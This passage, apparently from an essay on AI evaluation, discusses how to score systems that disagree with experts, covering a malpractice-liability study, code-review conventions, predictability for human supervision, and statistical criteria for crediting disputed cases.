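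*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines how people answer that second question. The study asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to imagine judging a malpractice case. An AI tool had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient had come to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

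When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to tell apart. German physicians also rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. This suggests that following an AI's advice to depart from guidelines doesn't automatically look negligent. But the study used one invented case and a tool the hospital already used routinely, and the ratings don't show which dose was better.

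An evaluator should therefore record both that the lower dose helps and that it departs from the guideline. The evidence that it helps comes from the trial. One patient who did well on the lower dose would be weak evidence, and without anything stronger, the evaluator should normally follow the guideline.

### A correct patch that breaks the conventions

The same separation works for a patch that fixes a bug but ignores the project's naming rules. Google requires three approvals for a code change, although one person can often give all of them. Another engineer checks that the code is understandable and does what its author says. An owner of that part of the code decides whether the change belongs there. The third approval is for following the programming language's style and best practices.

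A benchmark could also report these results separately. Tests or a demonstration would determine whether the patch fixes the bug, and maintainers would judge whether it follows their conventions. The maintainers in METR's merge study rejected patches for both kinds of fault, so a merge rate alone can't show which kind a system has.

But not every maintainer preference should count as a convention. Google tells reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal opinion, and to defer to the author unless another approach is easier to understand or works better. Its style rules also allow exceptions, for instance to make code faster. The people responsible for the code decide whether to accept a patch that breaks a rule for such a reason.

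The two cases differ in whether satisfying the experts makes the result worse. Renaming a few variables makes the patch acceptable and leaves the fix intact, while raising the dose to match the guideline would bring back the side effects.

### Are systems that decide like people easier to supervise?

Even if a system could be more accurate than experts, someone might still want it to decide as they do, so that people could predict its decisions and notice when something had gone wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) supports part of this argument with a hypothetical example. A doctor learns over a year that she can trust an AI system's advice about elderly patients. An update then makes the system 3% more accurate overall but introduces new errors on some of those patients. She doesn't know about these errors, so she may follow the system's advice when it is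 wrong.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) similarly argues that a simpler, more consistent and less capable system may produce better results in a team. In its user study, people worked with AI systems in a battle game. The researchers had planted failures in these systems. One occurred whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this pattern could avoid the failure by moving their soldiers.

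Both examples support making a system predictable, which is different from making it resemble an expert. No human player would fail because of an odd number of soldiers, but people could work around this failure once they understood it.

A system that copies experts' errors can make their supervision useless. Suppose a doctor and a system each misread 100 of 1,000 scans, and a further test correctly settles every disagreement. If the system makes the same mistakes as the doctor, they never disagree and all 100 mistakes remain. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on only about 10 scans. They disagree on about 180, so catching the other mistakes takes about 180 further tests.

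Those tests cost money, and a supervisor who faces too many disagreements may stop reviewing them carefully. These are good reasons to measure how well people and the system perform together, including how long the checking takes, but they don't justify counting the system's correct answers as errors when a doctor would have got them wrong.

### Who has to prove that the experts are wrong?

A developer could excuse any low score for agreement with experts by claiming that the system was right and the experts were wrong. Experts can be wrong, but that isn't enough to support the claim, because a weak system may be wrong far more often.

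Suppose an expert panel has accuracy p, the system has accuracy a, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and

probability that the system is right = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + p(1 − a))

If the panel is right 95% of the time and the system 80%, the system is right in only 17% of disagreements. If the system is right 98% of the time, that share rises to 72%. The developer can't assume the higher accuracy, because the evaluation is meant to measure it. Experts with a good record should therefore get the benefit of the doubt until other evidence favours the system.

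Before crediting a group of disagreements to the system, evaluators should require four things:

1. The developer specifies in advance which disagreements to check and what result would show that the system was right. Otherwise, it could search through many disagreements and publish only the ones it won.
2. The check uses evidence that could expose a mistake by either side, such as a biopsy, a measurement or a program's behaviour. The FDA warns that repeating either of the disputed tests gives no useful information about performance.
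3. The check also covers a random sample of cases where the system and the experts agree, and reviewers don't know which cases are in dispute.
4. The system wins too many disputes for luck to be a likely explanation. If each side were equally likely to be right, the system would win at least 11 of 20 disputes about 41% of the time, but at least 15 only about 2% of the time.

Approval from other AI models is a poor substitute for checking against human experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges unanimously called 31 medical responses appropriate. The stricter of two clinicians agreed on 74% of them, and the more lenient one on 84%. The clinicians could have been wrong when they disagreed, but the judges' unanimity doesn't prove they were.

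When no adequate check exists, the evaluator should report the disagreement as unresolved and credit neither side. Suppose a system and a panel disagree on 60 yes-or-no cases. Outcomes show that the system was right on 20 and the panel on 10, and the other 30 remain unresolved. The system is ahead by 10 cases, but if all 60 were resolved, it could lead by as many as 40 or trail by as many as 20. If the evaluator chose the 30 resolved cases at random from the 60, they are evidence about the rest. If they were the easiest to check, the system may have been right on most of them but wrong on most of the others.
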